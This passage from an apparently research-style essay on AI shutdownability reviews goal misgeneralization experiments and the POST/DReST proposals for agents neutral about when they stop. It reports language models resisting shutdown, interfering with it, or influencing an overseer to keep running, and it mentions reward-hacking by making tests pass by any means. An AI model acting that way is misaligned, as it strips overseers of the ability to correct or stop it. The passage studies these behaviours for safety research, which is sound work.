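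The paper first defines a goal loosely, as internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours, and then simplifies it to a reward for each state. It therefore assumes, rather than shows, that training produces a goal over states.

### A goal over histories that fits the same data

A goal that reads the past can fit the same training data and choose shutdown. Suppose that nobody asked the robot to stop during training, and that a request leaves no trace in the state. Take any vector $\theta$ from the compatible set and define

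$$R(s_0,\ldots,s_t) = \begin{cases} r^\theta(s_t) & \text{if nobody has asked the robot to stop,}\\ 1 & \text{if somebody has asked and } s_t \text{ is shutdown,}\\ 0 & \text{if somebody has asked and } s_t \text{ is any other state.}\end{cases}$$

In every training run, $R$ gives the same reward as $\theta$, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If somebody in the new building asks the robot to stop, shutting down has positive value under $R$ and every other plan has zero value, so the robot shuts down at any positive discount factor, however many chargers there are. If nobody asks, it follows the plan that is best under $\theta$. No reward vector over states can produce both behaviours, because the robot is in the same state whether or not somebody has asked it to stop.

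This construction proves that such a goal is possible, but not that it is likely. If "charger" replaces "shutdown" in the definition, the robot heads for the charger when asked to stop, and that goal fits the training data just as well. If the robot can stop or go to any of $n$ other places, and each is equally likely to be the one it favours after a request, it still avoids shutdown under $n/(n+1)$ of these goals. Moving from states to histories adds goals that respond to requests, but weighting all the goals equally doesn't favour them. Any prediction has to be based on why training produces some goals more often than others.

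### What could favour a goal over states

An agent's memory sets an upper limit on how much of the past its goal can involve. With $b$ bits of memory, a network can respond to the same observation in at most $2^b$ ways, depending on the past. A chatbot that reads its whole conversation has a very high limit. But an agent with a large memory may use it just to work out the present state, and have a goal that depends only on that state.

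If the training code computes reward from the final state alone, two runs that end in the same state earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the agent either to prefer one route or to be indifferent between routes. For example, if the corridor was the best route throughout training, an agent that always delivered coffee that way could have learned to value full cups or to value deliveries by the corridor.

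Today's language-model agents are trained on both kinds of signal. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up this training, describes web and search agents that learn from outcome rewards and software agents that learn from running code. A test suite that checks the finished program gives the same score to two transcripts that end with the same files, so the reward depends on the final files and the task in the opening instructions. A person or model that rates the whole transcript can also reward the steps the agent took, its explanations and its tone. Such a rating depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, and the agent can raise it by describing its work well. The outcome check therefore more closely fits a goal about the state of the files, but it fits equally well with a goal of making the tests pass by any means.

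Most goals over histories are complex, because assigning a separate value to every history takes an enormous table. If training favors goals that a network can represent compactly, it will rarely produce the arbitrary goals that the counting argument over histories includes. But simple goals need not be defined over states. "Stop if someone has asked" needs only one extra bit of memory, and for a system that learned from text, "do what the first message requested" may be simpler than any description of how the world should end up.

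### What trained agents turned out to pursue

The clearest evidence comes from agents tested in situations where two goals that had matched in training led to different behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent's behaviour depended on its own position in the level, not the coin's. The agent had learned an unintended goal from what Krakovna and Kramár call the compatible set, and that goal was still defined over states.

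Another of Langosco and colleagues' environments contains keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it always made sense to pick up every key. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it had no use for. The value of a key depends on how many keys the agent has already picked up and how many chests remain, but the agent behaved as if keys were worth having in themselves. Its learned tendency responded mainly to keys it could see, even though the reward depended on something it had done earlier.

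*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay near the top right corner. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, depending on the layout. Eleven channels, groups of units within one layer, tracked the cheese's position, and changing their values partly redirected the agent to other squares. The network pursued at least two targets, both of them places in the current maze.

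In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a recurrent network that played the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban and had not been designed to plan. Using simple probes, they could read from its internal state which way it expected to push each box, and changing that state changed its route. The network also did better when it had more time to compute before moving. Its actions therefore depended on both the board and a plan it carried from step to step. The plan served to get boxes onto their targets, and whether they are there depends only on the current board, so the memory appears to hold calculations rather than something the agent valued about the past.

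Language models' behaviour often depends on the wording of the conversation. Thorstad reports a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team to the experiment in which models avoided being switched off between maths problems. The resistance disappeared when the team told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next task. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. If the models had a lasting goal of staying on, they should have kept resisting after a clearer instruction. The result fits better with an agent that was trying to finish its task and misread what the user wanted, though three models and one type of task can't rule out a survival goal in other models or tasks.

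### Same state, same information, different past

None of these experiments distinguishes a goal over states from a goal over histories. In the games, the current screen shows nearly everything that matters. In the conversations, a new instruction changes both the history and what the model knows about the user's wishes. An agent that cares only about the state of the world will respond to that information, as the tiger-problem agent responded to growls.

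A proper test needs two runs with different pasts that leave the world in the same state and the agent with the same beliefs about that state. Suppose the coffee robot has time for one delivery, and Ana and Ben want coffee equally. In one run, Ana asked the robot for a cup earlier, and in the other she didn't. In a simulator, the researcher can erase every trace of the request outside the robot's memory, including Ana's own memory of it, and show the robot a trustworthy display of what both people want now. A robot that cares only about who has coffee will choose between Ana and Ben the same way in both runs, while one that cares about honouring requests will favour Ana in the run where she asked.

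The researcher should repeat the comparison many times and swap the two people's roles, so that chance or a preference for one desk doesn't decide the result. A difference would show that the past itself affects the choice, though this could be a habit left over from training and not a goal. Finding no difference would show only that this part of the past didn't matter. With a recurrent network, the researcher could also copy the memory from one run into the other and see whether the choice follows the memory.

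A researcher could test a language model by comparing its choice after a full transcript with its choice in a new conversation that describes the current state. The description would have to include every fact relevant to the future, such as what the user still wants. Models respond to wording, so the researcher would also need to test a reworded transcript of the same events to measure how much wording alone changes the choice.

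### Training an agent to be neutral about when it stops

A designer can also choose a goal domain and try to train an agent to have goals over it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that agents should have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition called POST. Such an agent might prefer a ten-step run with three coins to a ten-step run with one, but would have no preference between either of these and any five-step run. Here "no preference" means that the agent chooses at random. The preferences concern whole runs, and no utility function can represent them, because they violate the completeness condition that Bowling and colleagues' results require. Krakovna and Kramár's proof depends on the agent comparing stopping with carrying on, which an agent like this never does.

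Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this into a reward function called DReST. The agent plays the same small gridworld many times in a row. It collects coins, and it can press a button that delays the end of the run. On the $i$-th run, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, and $k$ is the number of available lengths. The divisor $m$ is the highest total coin value available in a run of that length, so the best long run and the best short run initially earn the same reward. Each time the agent repeats a length, the reward for choosing it again falls.

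Suppose $\lambda=0.9$, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects the best coins for the length it chose. The first run earns 1. The second earns $0.9^{0.5}$, about 0.95, if it has the same length as the first, and $0.9^{-0.5}$, about 1.05, if it has the other length. Over 32 runs, always choosing the longer length earns a total of 15.9, while choosing either length with equal probability each time earns 32.7 on average. Alternating would earn slightly more, 32.9, but the agent can't do this because it can't see or remember what it chose in earlier runs.

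The reward therefore depends on a record the agent cannot access, as the count-based novelty bonus did. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward always picks each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible. The design relies on the agent's limited memory, because an agent that remembered its past choices could learn a rule based on them instead of choosing at random as the designers intended.

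The experiments used two measures. *Neutrality* is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of run length, and with two lengths its maximum is 1. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the most valuable coin is worth 3. Ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and took that coin. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't.

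*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) moved from lookup tables to neural networks, using 976 gridworlds for training and 200 gridworlds of new designs for testing. A later version fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about how long to run. The table gives average scores, which come from unseen tests in every row but the first. PPO and A2C are policy-gradient algorithms.

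| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one gridworld | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural network, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Among the neural networks, the ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training gridworlds but less useful on the test gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps the DReST agents from memorising the training set.

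Dividing by $m$ looks impractical for complicated tasks, because nobody knows their highest possible score. Thornley and colleagues therefore left $m$ out in one gridworld and varied how valuable one length was compared with the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. A threshold of 0.5 is loose, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time also has an entropy of 0.5.

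Thornley argues that an agent can toss a coin between a long run and a short one without resisting shutdown half the time. In the real world, the agent chooses between gambles over run lengths, and resisting shutdown usually uses up something, such as time or effort. Under further conditions, POST implies that the agent won't give anything up to change how likely it is to run for longer. In the strongest version, it adds up the value of an option at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is.

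One test question shows how this differs from ordinary maximisation. A model writing a speech for a mayor has a 60% chance of stopping early with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of stopping late with one that scores 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score 3 and 8. The change raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a maximiser makes it. A neutral agent compares the unweighted sums, 4 + 9 and 3 + 8, and leaves the chances alone.

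DReST training used only questions whose outcomes were certain, so these gambles were new to the models. In the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Qwen's average probability of interfering was 0.62 before training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Interfering was each model's most likely answer to more than half of the questions before training and to almost none afterwards. An earlier test with a smaller Llama model was less informative, because the rate at which the model chose to influence a human overseer to keep itself running fell from 91% to 47%, about what random answers would give.

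Thorstad objects that neutral agents do worse at tasks that are worth more time, because they choose the longer run only half the time. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run offers 1,000, an ordinary agent collects 1,000 and a neutral agent averages about 500. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad points out that the number of lost coins can grow without limit. With two lengths, though, the neutral agent always averages at least half of the best total. Cullen and colleagues chose the measure knowing this, because an agent that reliably takes the longer run has the preference they want to avoid. They still have to test how well neutral agents do at tasks where length matters.

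John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a different objection, that incomplete preferences lead agents into strategies that are worse by their own standards. Suppose an agent has no preference between a long run with three coins and a short run with two, or between that short run and a long run with one coin. It may swap the first for the second and then the second for the third, ending up with a long run that it ranks below the one it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that agents with incomplete preferences need not behave this way. One way to avoid it is to refuse any option worse than one already given up, but this makes the agent's choices depend on the past. An agent that turned down a short run with two coins would then have a reason to avoid a shutdown that leaves it with a short run and no coins.

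The proposal is meant as a safeguard for agents that have learned bad goals, so it fails if neutrality is as hard to teach as good goals are. Cullen and colleagues expect it to be easier, because a program can observe exactly how long a run lasted and because the rule is simple. The first evidence, from their control questions, is mixed. When interfering with shutdown required no sacrifice, Qwen became close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. This also means that neutrality gives an agent no reason to refuse a way of avoiding shutdown that requires no sacrifice. When interfering improved the result at every run length, Qwen favoured it, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama had apparently learned something closer to "leave the shutdown time alone", a rule that fits the training questions about as well as neutrality does if one ignores how often each answer appeared.
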